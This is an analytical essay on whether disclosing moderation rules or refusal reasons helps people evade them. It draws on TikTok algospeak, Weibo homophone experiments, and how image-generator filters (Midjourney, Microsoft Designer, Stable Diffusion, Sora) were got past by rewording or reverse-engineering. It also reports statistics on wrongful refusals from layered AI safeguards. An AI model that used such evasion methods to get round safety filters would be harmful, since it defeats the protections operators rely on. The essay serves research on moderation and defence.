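These were mostly everyday tasks, such as explanations and short stories, so they provide little evidence about false refusals. The defence treats every refused request as harmful, including those refused by mistake. If the system refuses the trainer's first request, it may become more likely to refuse an honest rewording too, even if an explanation has shown the trainer what to correct. Someone could also provoke refusals deliberately to make the system refuse more of other people's requests. Updating the defence separately for each account would limit this, but an attacker could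 then start again with a new account.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports an automated attack that succeeded against classifiers from both Anthropic and OpenAI. This shows that automated attacks can defeat deployed classifiers, but it does not show on its own that knowing whether each attempt was blocked was enough for the attack to succeed. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, since defences that examine one interaction at a time struggle against this attack. Such monitoring could detect a long search without making refusals less informative to the people who receive them.

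## Do people evade rules they know or rules they guess?

Social media users were rewording posts to get past moderation software long before anyone automated this kind of rewording against chatbots. On TikTok, creators write "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide", "seggs" for "sex" and sometimes "clock app" for TikTok itself. This coded vocabulary is usually called algospeak. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, describe it as deliberately shortening, misspelling or replacing words in a post. The writer wants other people to understand the word and the moderation software to miss it.

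Platforms differ in how much they reveal about their rules. If people mostly evade rules they know, an AI system has reason to say little when it refuses. If they evade rules they have only guessed at, withholding explanations may prevent less evasion than its supporters hope, and may also lead people to avoid words that nobody has banned.

### How a substitute spreads

Suppose a teacher posts a sex-education video and it disappears, or hardly anyone sees it. The teacher guesses that the word "sex" was the cause and writes "seggs" the next time. That video does well, so other creators copy the spelling. Eventually the platform may treat "seggs" like "sex", and creators need a new substitute. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Klug says "the platform learns" and describes people moving from altered spellings to new codes, images and gestures as it does.

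Guesses about a platform's rules are unreliable because a video can do badly for different reasons. The platform may remove a video and say so, but it can also reduce the video's reach without telling anyone, which users call shadowbanning. A video can also do badly because it was dull. Suppose one video in five flops regardless of its wording. A creator who changes a word after every flop will see the next video do better four times out of five. After a few rounds the substitute will seem to work, even though the word never mattered, and the creator has little reason to risk the original word again.

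According to the BBC's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), many users believe that platforms keep a secret list of forbidden words, and they change their behaviour whether or not they are right. A YouTube spokesperson told the BBC that the company has no list of banned or restricted words and that context matters. Users could still be partly right, because a classifier trained on examples can learn to penalise a word that nobody put on a list.

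### Instagram's restricted tags

Instagram came closer to showing its users the rule. It blocked searches for some tags used by people who promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Anyone who searched for a blocked tag could see that it no longer worked.

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million of this community's posts from 2011 to 2014. They found altered spellings of 17 restricted tags, about 40 per tag on average, which became more complex over time. Engagement with the altered tags was 15–30% higher than with the originals. Georgia Tech's summary of the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), reports that posts under the new spellings also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the wider community's posts did.

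The data can't establish that the bans made things worse, despite the headline of that summary. The members who moved to the new spellings may have been the most committed, and would have posted and responded more anyway. People who gave up when their usual tag stopped working would leave few traces in a collection of posts. There was also no similar community that Instagram had left alone, so nobody knows how engagement would have changed without the restrictions.

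People may also use these spellings for reasons other than evasion. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) later studied more than two million Instagram posts and found that spelling variation in the same kind of community became more frequent over time. They point out that distinctive language also helps a group build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. A newcomer might copy an odd spelling to fit in, without knowing that it began as a way around a search block.

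The Georgia Tech team suggested instead that Instagram leave the tags searchable and change the results. It could first show links to organisations that offer help, or suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. Users would then have less reason to look for another spelling, because the search would still work.

### TikTok creators and the rules they imagine

TikTok publishes no official list of banned words, as PBS's *Is Social Media Censorship Unaliving Language?* explains, so creators guess and share their guesses. Klug and colleagues searched the app for 70 known examples of algospeak, contacted 198 creators, and interviewed 19 of them in June and July 2022.

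Nine of the creators had worked out what to avoid by trial and error. Four had studied TikTok's published guidelines, and four had watched what other creators did. One believed in a hidden "list of unapproved words" because TikTok had deleted the sound from a video that named a sex toy, but admitted to "speculating" about what the app censored. Another spoke openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others thought they needed a code word for the subject. Creators therefore disagreed about how much caution the same topic required, and at least some of them must have been wrong.

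Some creators had better evidence for their guesses. One who made educational videos about sexual assault said that TikTok had removed a video for harassment after she spelled out the word "harassment", while videos with the word partly censored stayed up. If that was the cause, the software had confused discussing harassment with committing it. Another creator described posting a video on LGBTQ issues eleven times, with a lot of algospeak, before TikTok recommended it to other users. This would look much like the iterative searches that attackers run against chatbots, although the researchers regarded the creator's content as harmless.

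Most of the creators thought that algospeak worked, though not every time, and one put its success rate at 90%. Twelve had noticed the software starting to detect substitutes. Some responded by using emoji or gestures, or by whispering a word. The creators usually went to this trouble because they considered the moderation random, inaccurate or biased against groups they belonged to. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist at the University of Illinois, calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship" in an interview with Diana Yates, and says that TikTok's moderation disproportionately affects users who are already marginalised.

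The researchers recruited only creators who used algospeak, so the interviews can't show how many creators know the rules and follow them, or how many have never thought about them. The researchers also had no access to TikTok's reasons for its decisions, so they couldn't check whether creators were right about what had triggered a removal.

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, a larger study by Andy Zhao of Cornell University, is at least not limited to people who agree to an interview. It analysed more than 200,000 film-recap videos from 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels, most of them also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The word "perceived" in the title is important because researchers can tell from a caption that its author altered a word, but not whether the platform would have objected to the original.

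### Homophones on Weibo

An experiment on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, came closer to testing a guess against the censor's behaviour. Many Chinese words sound alike, and Weibo users had long taken advantage of this. They wrote "river crab" when protesting against censorship, because it sounds almost the same as the word for "harmonise", a slang term for censorship.

In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015), Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert automated the practice. They had no copy of the censors' list, so they compared 4,441 censored posts with 11.7 million ordinary ones, looked for words that were unusually common in the censored posts, and added popular search terms from a site that collects censored posts. They then republished each of 608 censored posts in two versions, the original and one in which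 a program had replaced the suspect words with similar-sounding ones, and watched both for 48 hours.

| | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually within 48 hours | 31 | 177 |
| No longer visible after 48 hours, for any reason | 226 | 239 |

The altered posts were slightly more likely to appear, but about 41% of the visible posts in each group had disappeared by the end. The researchers report that altered posts lasted three times as long, an average of 3.9 hours against 1.3. That comparison covers only the posts in the third row, which include just 31 originals. Most of the other originals that disappeared seem to have done so when Weibo shut the accounts that posted them. The altered wording probably delayed some removals, which may matter a great deal for news that people pass on within hours,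 but it didn't keep a larger share of the visible posts online.

More than half of the original posts also stayed up, though Weibo had censored all of them before. The researchers suggest that the censors cared less about new accounts with no followers, or about events no longer topical. If so, a list of words was only part of the rule. Someone whose altered post stayed up might credit the new wording even if the censors had just lost interest in the subject.

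Weibo also gave its users little information about its rules. It rejected 17 of the posts with a notice that they broke its rules or "related regulations and policies", without specifying which. At least 70 others produced the message "Successfully posted" but never became visible to anyone else. These false confirmations resemble the decoys that some researchers propose for chatbots, and checking from a second account was enough to detect them.

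Readers could usually get the gist despite the substitutions. Native speakers reported difficulty in only 3% of readings, although they could recover all the original words in just 30%. The instructions had told them that some words had been replaced. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) report in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that heavier alteration generally makes a text harder both to detect and to understand, but they used sentences written for the experiment and tested language models instead of human readers.

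Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated that if Weibo added every substitute to its blocked list, it would wrongly match nearly 20 million posts a day, about a fifth of everything on the site, because the substitutes also occurred in ordinary writing. Checking the matches by hand would take more than 15 hours of work a day for each censored word. A platform that blocks substitutes this way therefore creates more false removals, and the TikTok interviews suggest that false removals are one reason people use algospeak.

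### Would telling people the rule make evasion worse?

Instagram is the strongest example here for the view that knowledge leads to evasion. Users could see which tags had stopped working, and new spellings of those tags multiplied. But the restriction was also very easy to get around, because it applied to particular tags and changing one letter made a different tag. People who wanted to find each other would probably have noticed the restriction even if Instagram had concealed it, because their searches would have stopped turning up new posts. The study shows that a list of exact words achieves little once users notice it, but it provides much less evidence about what a detailed explanation adds.

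TikTok and Weibo provide better evidence that concealment doesn't prevent evasion. TikTok creators who had never seen a list invented substitutes anyway, and the Weibo researchers inferred a usable list from what the censors had removed. Secrecy probably also led some creators to disguise words that were never at risk, which open rules might have prevented. Neither case can show that publishing the rules would have reduced evasion overall. A creator who saw the list might stop disguising harmless words but become much better at disguising the rest.

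The answer probably depends on who reads the rule. A sex educator whose videos break no rule would mainly learn which words are safe, or that the software is making a mistake worth reporting. Someone determined to post forbidden material would need somewhat less trial and error. The Instagram study followed a community whose content the platform wanted to discourage, while the TikTok interviews were mostly with people who believed they had done nothing wrong. Comparing the two therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the rule from the differences between the groups.

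An experiment could separate evasion of known rules from evasion of guessed ones. A platform would give a random half of its users a specific reason whenever it removed a post and give the other half a bare notice. It would then count how many of each group's later posts were disguised, with separate counts for acceptable and forbidden posts. None of these studies did this. They also mostly observed people who had already chosen to evade, so they provide little evidence about anyone who read a rule and followed it.

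Critics of secrecy don't think creators should have to wait for such evidence. The digital-rights group EFF compares a platform that hides its rules from the people who earn a living on it to a boss who won't tell employees what their job is. Banks have the same reason to hide the thresholds of their fraud filters, so EFF exaggerates when it calls content moderation the only major field where people accept that explaining a system would stop it working. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. EFF describes Tracking Exposed, a group that asks volunteers to install browser plug-ins and uses the data to measure what platforms promote or bury.

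Chatbot users can usually test a guess about forbidden words faster than TikTok creators can. A refusal arrives within seconds and is normally recognisable, whereas a creator may wait days for view counts that could have many explanations. False beliefs should therefore be easier to correct among chatbot users. Some will remain, because a model may decline a request once and accept the identical request on the next try. A user who changed a word between tries will naturally think the change worked, and may pass the tip on to others.

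## What happened when image generators banned words?

Image generators such as Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E and Stable Diffusion turn a written prompt into a picture. Several have used lists of banned words as a safeguard, and for a time Midjourney told users which word had blocked their request.

Before a prompt reaches the image model, software checks it against a list of forbidden words and phrases and rejects it if it contains any. This costs almost nothing, and a developer can add a word in minutes. The weakness is that the software only matches strings of letters. The model learned from captioned pictures to respond to meaning, so different words for the same thing produce similar results.

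Suppose a developer bans the word "dog" to prevent pictures of dogs. A request for a puppy still produces a dog, but the list blocks a request for a hot dog. The developer can add "puppy", then the breeds, then the misspellings, but a user can still get a picture of a dog with any description the list misses.

Microsoft's Bing Image Creator also seems to have banned the names of two Roman rulers. The technology news site 404 Media reported in *Et Tu, Bing?* that the tool rejected "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" every time, but accepted "Caesar" alone and drew a Roman leader.

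### Midjourney named the word

For The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), the journalist Debbie Nathan asked two services for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse. Midjourney replied "The word 'abortion' is banned" and warned that she could lose access if she got around the filter to break its rules. DALL-E 2 replied "It looks like this request may not follow our content policy." Midjourney gave an element-level reason, the specific word it had banned, while DALL-E 2 didn't even give a category.

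Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, had run into the same list when she tried to make a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies placentas. She tested other words and sent the results to MIT Technology Review, which reported that Midjourney blocked "cervix", "fallopian tubes" and other reproductive terms but allowed "liver" and "kidney". Nathan found that Midjourney also blocked "speculum", a basic gynaecological instrument, but not "stethoscope". The company justified its bans by comparing its standard to that of a PG-13 film.

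Rockwell and Nathan also found that they could get pictures of a blocked medical subject by wording the prompt differently. The pictures contained nudity and injuries that neither had asked for. The list of banned words had hidden the model's tendency to sexualise women's bodies without correcting it. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that blocking prompts produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives", and that developers should fix the training data instead.

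Naming the word probably saved Nathan very little work. Her prompt had ten words, so she could have found a single banned one in at most four tests by removing half the words at a time, or guessed it without testing. Disclosure matters more when users pool what they learn, because a service that names one word per refusal gradually reveals its list. TokenizedHQ's user guide *Are you looking for a list of banned words in Midjourney?* describes Midjourney's list as unpublished and constantly revised, and points readers to a community-maintained list. Naming banned words also makes it easier for critics to see a pattern, such as a ban on reproductive anatomy that spares other organs.

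Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told The Intercept that he was testing smarter algorithms that "won't rely on 'banned words'". A help page for a sister service, niji・journey's *My prompt is constantly getting rejected, what am I doing wrong?*, now attributes rejections to an "AI Moderator" and lists common causes but not banned words. One cause is listing clothes among the things to leave out of the picture, which a user might not realise amounts to asking for nudity. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* state that a prompt is not necessarily allowed just because it passes the automatic check. Someone who finds a gap in the filter can still lose their account for breaking the rule.

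### Microsoft kept it vague

In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, made without her consent, spread on Twitter. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to groups on 4chan and Telegram that used Designer, a Microsoft image tool. 404 Media later explained that the users had avoided explicit terms and either altered her name or referred to her indirectly.

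According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, Microsoft said its explicit-content filters had been running and it had found "no evidence that they were bypassed". It still strengthened its text filtering. Microsoft's statement and 404 Media's account could both be accurate, because a word filter doesn't detect or record a prompt that contains no listed word.

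After the fix, users noticed a change in the pictures. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a complaint that the names of several celebrities now produced only "generic girls". Users could tell that the tool had changed without reading a refusal, since anyone who knows a celebrity's face can see when a picture shows someone else. But honest users got no explanation of why the picture was wrong.

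Two months later, a Microsoft engineer wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission about the image tool in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Reporters had found that it put demons and monsters in images about abortion rights and produced pictures of underage drinking and drug use. Microsoft then blocked "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang reference to cannabis. When Stuff (2024) tried these phrases, Copilot replied that "something may have triggered Microsoft's Responsible AI guidelines", without naming a word or a category. Users could still easily guess what was blocked, because each prompt contained only two words.

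IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that the new blocks also covered a misspelling. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) notes that the tool could still produce other troubling pictures, such as violent car crashes. Microsoft also began warning users that repeated violations could lead to suspension. Such a warning is hard on honest users if it doesn't identify the violation. Midjourney made a similar threat, but its users knew which word to avoid.

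### The hidden list in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, an open-source model released in 2022, came with a filter that checked each finished picture. The filter's code was public, but its developers had hidden the list of concepts it blocked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how the filter operated and recovered most of the list.

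The filter converts each picture into 768 numbers using CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to give a picture and its caption similar numbers. The filter then compares these with the stored numbers for 17 forbidden concepts and blacks out the picture if its similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's threshold. If the picture resembles one of three other concepts, all describing children, the filter lowers the thresholds slightly.

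The developers had published the numbers for each concept but not the words behind them. To recover the words, the researchers ran CLIP on the 10,000 most common English words and several lists of rude words and body parts, then looked for numbers that matched. This took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone can rent for less than a dollar. With some guesswork about short phrases, they recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. They later learned of a plain list of the words, which confirmed the result.

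All 17 concepts concerned sex or nudity, and the filter ignored violence and gore. Rando and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented developers, such as someone building a children's app on Stable Diffusion, from judging the risk and adding stronger filters. Secrecy also made the filter's mistakes harder to understand. A prompt for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit triggered the filter in 8 of 15 attempts, but the same prompt with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman never did.

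The developers said they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accept this as a valid reason but think the drawbacks were greater. The secrecy was a form of security through obscurity and gave only weak protection against misuse. The researchers could get explicit pictures past the filter with a general method that didn't require knowing the list, and people who ran the model themselves could remove the filter from the code.

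The researchers extend their argument to closed services such as DALL-E. Secrecy may protect these services somewhat more, because outsiders can't run a dictionary through the filter on their own machines and have to submit requests one at a time to a company that can watch them. But the argument about outside review applies just as much, since outsiders know even less about what a closed filter misses.

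### Sora 2 and the copyright block

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes classifiers that check the prompt. Further checks, including one by a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, cover the video's frames and sound. OpenAI also adjusted its prompt filters and blocklists after outside testers tried to defeat them. At launch it blocked videos of real people unless those people had consented through the app.

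Users immediately made videos of famous cartoon characters. OpenAI at first allowed this unless the owner objected, but soon required the owner's permission. Refusals then read, "This content may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content." This message gives roughly the category of the problem, but if a prompt contains little more than the title of a video game, the category also shows which part of the prompt triggered the refusal.

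404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* describes how a reporter received a refusal message after naming a Nintendo game, then reworded the request and got an accurate recreation of the game. Indirect wording also produced a video of a person closely resembling a real streamer. 404 Media says it doesn't know exactly how OpenAI moderated Sora, but OpenAI had described checks on both the prompt and the finished video, so these videos presumably passed both.

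OpenAI's published tests show little about how common this was because they covered six categories, none of which was copyright. Across those categories, the output checks missed between 0.3% and 4.9% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked between 0.9% and 5.4% of acceptable ones.

The new block also caused false refusals. According to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, Sora refused to show public-domain characters such as Steamboat Willie, and gave the copyright message for a request to show Dracula in Paris. From that message, the user could at least tell what kind of mistake the system had made, but other refusals were harder to learn from. In *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports trying three times to make a video from nearly identical images and being blocked only on the third attempt.

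OpenAI shut down its Sora video app in April 2026. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), the restrictions on celebrities dampened interest in the app, although chief executive Sam Altman reportedly told employees that closing it would free resources for new models. The app may return, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

### What newer image tools check and disclose

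OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks each request against policy before the image model receives it. A second model then checks the text and images going in and the picture coming out. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the larger of two image models, 77% of these prompts led to an acceptable picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. The previous version produced such pictures for 1.64% of prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

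Most of the hostile prompts therefore produced a harmless picture instead of a refusal. The sender can see that the attempt failed but gets no explanation, and may not know whether a safeguard intervened or the model drew something else on its own.

Adding layers of safeguards can also cause many more wrongful refusals for honest users. In tests for OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), filters on prompts and pictures missed 4.5% of unsafe cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable ones. When the chat model could also refuse requests, misses fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. The test prompts were difficult ones from outside testers, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer errors of both kinds.

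OpenAI's error messages to developers have become more specific. In the forum post *Gpt-image-1 Moderation Blocks Prompts Allowed by DALL·E 3 (Pop Culture References)*, a developer quotes an error that warns only of possible disallowed content in the request. A newer error, quoted in the forum post *API Issue*, gives the category, "sexual", and the stage, "output", which means the picture triggered the block, but like the older message it doesn't name a word.

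Google Cloud uses numerical codes for a similar purpose. Its documentation sorts them into 13 categories and usually shows whether the prompt or the picture caused the problem. The message shown with a code can be less accurate than the code itself. In LetsPlay's forum post in *Need assistance*, the message gives "sensitive words" as the reason and suggests rephrasing, but the code stands for content involving a child. A user who believed the message might look for a rude word when the only problem was a mention of a child.

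The category given for a refusal can also be enough to identify the word that triggered it. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer asked for a close-up of "John Smith" in a sharp suit, a prompt with only one name, and received a code that means "celebrity" in Google's table.

Users of Google's tools can also learn from the number of pictures they get back. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* explains that fewer pictures than requested means the filter blocked some of them. Someone who asks for four and receives one learns that the prompt was acceptable but most of the results weren't, which is a rough measure of how close the request came to the filter's limit.

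### What naming the trigger would give away

| The filter checks | Naming the trigger would reveal | How long this would stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| The words in the prompt | An exact entry on the list | Until the developer blocks the replacement wording |
| The meaning of the prompt | The subject or purpose that the rule forbids | As long as the rule lasts, but it may not help anyone get past the filter |
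| The finished picture | What the classifier detected in that picture | Often only for that picture, because the next one will differ |

How long a replacement for a banned word keeps working depends partly on who finds out about it. Microsoft changed Designer within about a week of the Swift images spreading. A replacement that a user keeps private may last much longer, because the developer can't block it without first noticing the pictures it produces.

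A filter that checks meaning is harder to exploit because replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change the meaning. If the filter blocks a picture for showing a living politician, an honest user can switch to an invented one, but someone who wants the real politician has to find a description that gets past the filter and still produces the right face. Such descriptions exist, and a new version of the filter may block them or let others through. The developer who complained about gpt-image-1 had a prompt for a *Star Wars* scene with Yoda that DALL-E 3 accepted and the newer model blocked. Users' knowledge of which wordings work can go out of date without any announcement, even if the written rule stays the same.

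A filter on the finished picture is hard to learn from because the user controls the picture only indirectly. At the rate that Rando and colleagues measured, someone who wanted the swimsuit picture could have resent the same prompt and succeeded after about two attempts on average, without knowing that the filter had confused Trump with indecency.

Knowing which stage blocked a request may be more useful than knowing what triggered the block. An honest user who learns that the prompt passed but the picture was blocked can reasonably try the same prompt again, while an attacker learns from the same message that only the last check remains. Leaving the stage out of the message might not hide it, because a tool can reject a prompt almost immediately but has to make a picture before rejecting it.

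## Should exact moderation thresholds be published?

The moderators of an online craft forum want members to talk about pottery as well as sell it. They remove a post if more than one in ten of its author's posts link to the author's own shop. Members know that the forum limits self-promotion, but not the exact figure. If the moderators published it, an honest potter could count links and stay within the limit, but a seller who only wanted to advertise could post nine comments like "Lovely glaze!" for every link. The forum would then get just as many adverts, plus a lot of filler.

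Social media companies also object to publishing exact thresholds because some users will stop just short of them. Whether this matters depends on what the threshold measures. If the forum allowed one shop link a week, a seller who posted exactly one a week would be doing what the moderators wanted. The one-in-ten rule is easier to abuse because the ratio is only a stand-in for being a good member, and a seller can improve it by posting filler without becoming a better member.

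Moderators can also publish a rule without revealing how far they let members exceed it. A forum's rule might allow one post in ten to link to a shop, while its busy moderators ignore a member until two in ten do. Announcing this would make two in ten the real limit, even for members who would otherwise have kept to one.

### The case for publishing

In 2018 a group of human rights organisations, advocates and academics set out the opposing view in the Santa Clara Principles. According to the Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*, companies should publish how many posts they remove and how many accounts they suspend. They should also tell all users what they prohibit, tell each affected user why they removed the post or suspended the account, and offer an appeal.

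An appeal isn't worth much without a specific reason to contest. If moderators tell a potter only that a post was too promotional, the potter can only disagree. If they give the exact limit on links, the potter can point out that two of the links went to a museum's shop. Exact rules also make decisions more consistent, since two moderators who count links will agree more often than two who judge whether someone seems pushy.

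The principles don't require companies to publish every threshold, though. Under them, companies should identify the rule that a post broke. The current version allows exceptions to individual notice for cases such as spam, phishing and malware, if the company states those exceptions openly.

### What Facebook disclosed

In 2017 The Guardian published leaked documents that appeared to be Facebook's internal rules for moderators. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018), the documents told moderators to leave up threats of violence against women, children and ethnic groups if the threats weren't too specific. Someone who wanted to frighten a person could learn from this how much detail to leave out. Facebook presumably treated vague threats more leniently because they may be less likely to be carried out, but they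 can frighten the recipient just as much. The leak also let critics object to the rule, which they couldn't do while it was secret.

A year later Facebook itself published its enforcement guidelines. Bickert (2018), who ran the company's content policy, wrote in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* that users would understand where the company drew the line in difficult cases and outside experts could suggest improvements. Bickert also said the public standards now closely mirrored those Facebook's reviewers used. Facebook also began to let people appeal when it removed a post for nudity or sexual activity, hate speech or graphic violence, and promised that a person would review each appeal, typically within 24 hours.

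Bickert described the company's approach as "extremely prescriptive" because it wanted more than 7,500 reviewers, working in over 40 languages, to decide as objectively as possible. On any large platform, precise rules make reviewers more consistent, but publishing them also gives users the clearest idea of how far they can go without breaking them.

Facebook counted "strikes" against people who broke its rules, but in August 2018 it declined to say how many led to a suspension, because it didn't want people to game the system. The Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its moderation decisions, complained that the penalties could be disproportionate and opaque. In 2021 Facebook published the limits. A second strike brought a one-day ban on posting, and a fifth brought a 30-day ban. In 2023 its parent company, by then renamed Meta, moved the first one-day ban to the seventh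 strike for most violations. Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) cites independent experts who wanted less emphasis on punishment and more on education.

A published strike limit tells someone who wants to post forbidden material how many strikes they can risk. But Meta still removes each post it catches, so knowing the limit doesn't help anyone get a particular post past the moderators. Publishing it also lets an honest user with one mistaken strike know that their account is in no immediate danger. Meta treats the worst violations separately, and the Oversight Board asked it to list everything that earns a "severe strike" and how long each restriction lasts, according to the digital-rights database CYRILLA.

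### The list that Facebook kept secret

Facebook resisted publishing its list of dangerous individuals and organisations. Nobody on the list may have a presence on Facebook, and other users may not praise anyone in the strictest tier, even for peaceful activities. In October 2021, The Intercept published a leaked copy with more than 4,000 entries in its article *Revealed*.

Meta had argued that publication would endanger its employees and help banned groups get around the policy. Brian Fishman, its policy director for counterterrorism and dangerous organisations, called this "an adversarial space". The Oversight Board had recommended publication several times, but according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, these aren't binding, unlike the Board's decisions on individual posts.

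Critics objected that users couldn't obey a ban on praising people whom Facebook refused to name. EFF pointed out that some listed groups may play major roles in their countries' governments, so people there can hardly avoid discussing them. A moderator told The Intercept that the policy also applied to harmless jokes. Sharing a picture of Taika Waititi from *Jojo Rabbit* or a meme of an actor playing the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar could get someone banned.

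A well-known banned group would learn little from the leaked list, because it could already find out its status by creating a page and seeing whether Facebook took it down. Nearly 1,000 of the entries, a little under a quarter, came from a US Treasury sanctions list that anyone can read. The leak would be more useful to a small group that was not on the list, because it would then know that it had escaped notice.

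There seems to be no published evidence that evasion rose after any of these disclosures. Nobody appears to have counted evasive posts before and after, and a count of removals would be hard to interpret. Facebook had over 40% more reviewers when it published its guidelines in 2018 than a year earlier, so it might have removed more posts even if users' behavior hadn't changed. A count of removals would also miss successful evasion. Facebook published its strike limits three years later, which suggests that the earlier disclosure hadn't been a disaster. Facebook was better placed than anyone to measure the effect, but in its statements to The Intercept it made a prediction about circumvention and gave no measurements.

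### What happened when Reddit users learned the rules

Reddit has provided better evidence. Volunteers moderate its communities, called subreddits, and researchers can often see both what moderators told a user and what that user did next.

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) describes a field experiment on r/science, which had 13.5 million subscribers at the time. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers over 29 days in 2016. Software pinned the community's rules to the top of some discussions, chosen at random. The moderators didn't know which ones, so this couldn't influence their decisions. Displaying the rules increased the number of comments by newcomers by 70% on average and made each comment 8 percentage points more likely to comply with the rules.

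Moderators may still have had more work. In the month before the experiment, they had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. If 100 comments become 170 and the removal rate falls from 52% to 44%, removals rise from 52 to about 75, while acceptable comments nearly double, from 48 to 95.

Matias cautions that his software could observe only people who commented. The rules may have made people write more carefully, or they may have attracted careful people and put off careless ones. The rules were also general and set no numerical threshold that a user could stay just below.

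Reminders don't always work, either. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of several messages, some about social norms, and then a simulated newsfeed. None of the seven types of message significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content.

Other studies have looked at explanations given after a removal, which are closer to a chatbot's refusal. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who received an explanation had lower odds of another removal later. The study was observational, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. Moderators may make more effort to explain removals to people who seem to have made an honest mistake, and those people might have done better anyway.

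Removal alone may also explain part of the improvement. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), which was designed to isolate the effect of removal, found that Reddit users broke the rules less after their content was removed. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, reports a similar result from the University of Florida.

Explanations are at least useful to the people moderated. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts, and 37% didn't understand why. Users who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

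Fewer later removals can mean either better behaviour or better evasion. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They classed people as compliant if they neither cut back sharply on posting nor had an unusually high share of later posts moderated. Someone who learned to get forbidden posts past the moderators would also fit this definition. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether people who keep posting after an explanation are showing "genuine norm compliance or strategic circumvention".

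Zhou and colleagues also report that more elaborate explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. The study was observational. They tested 480 interactions between wording and circumstances, and only 33 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

### An experiment that may have caught both effects

In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested a feature that shows people a rule while they are writing a post. On r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark, and the feature can display a message and block the post until it does. In 2023 they randomly assigned 97,616 users in 33 subreddits to have the feature or not. Both groups remained subject to AutoModerator, Reddit's usual filter, which acts after someone submits a post.

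| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but more of their posts stayed up. AutoModerator removals fell by 35%. Removals by human moderators barely changed, and the researchers suspected that two effects offset each other, with some people giving up on rule-breaking posts and others altering theirs just enough to get past AutoModerator, for instance by adding punctuation to a banned word.

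Among people who went on to submit something, human moderators removed 17.7% more from those who had seen the guidance than from those who hadn't. Human removals also rose in subreddits that had relied heavily on AutoModerator, where the guidance was most likely to reveal the patterns the filter used.

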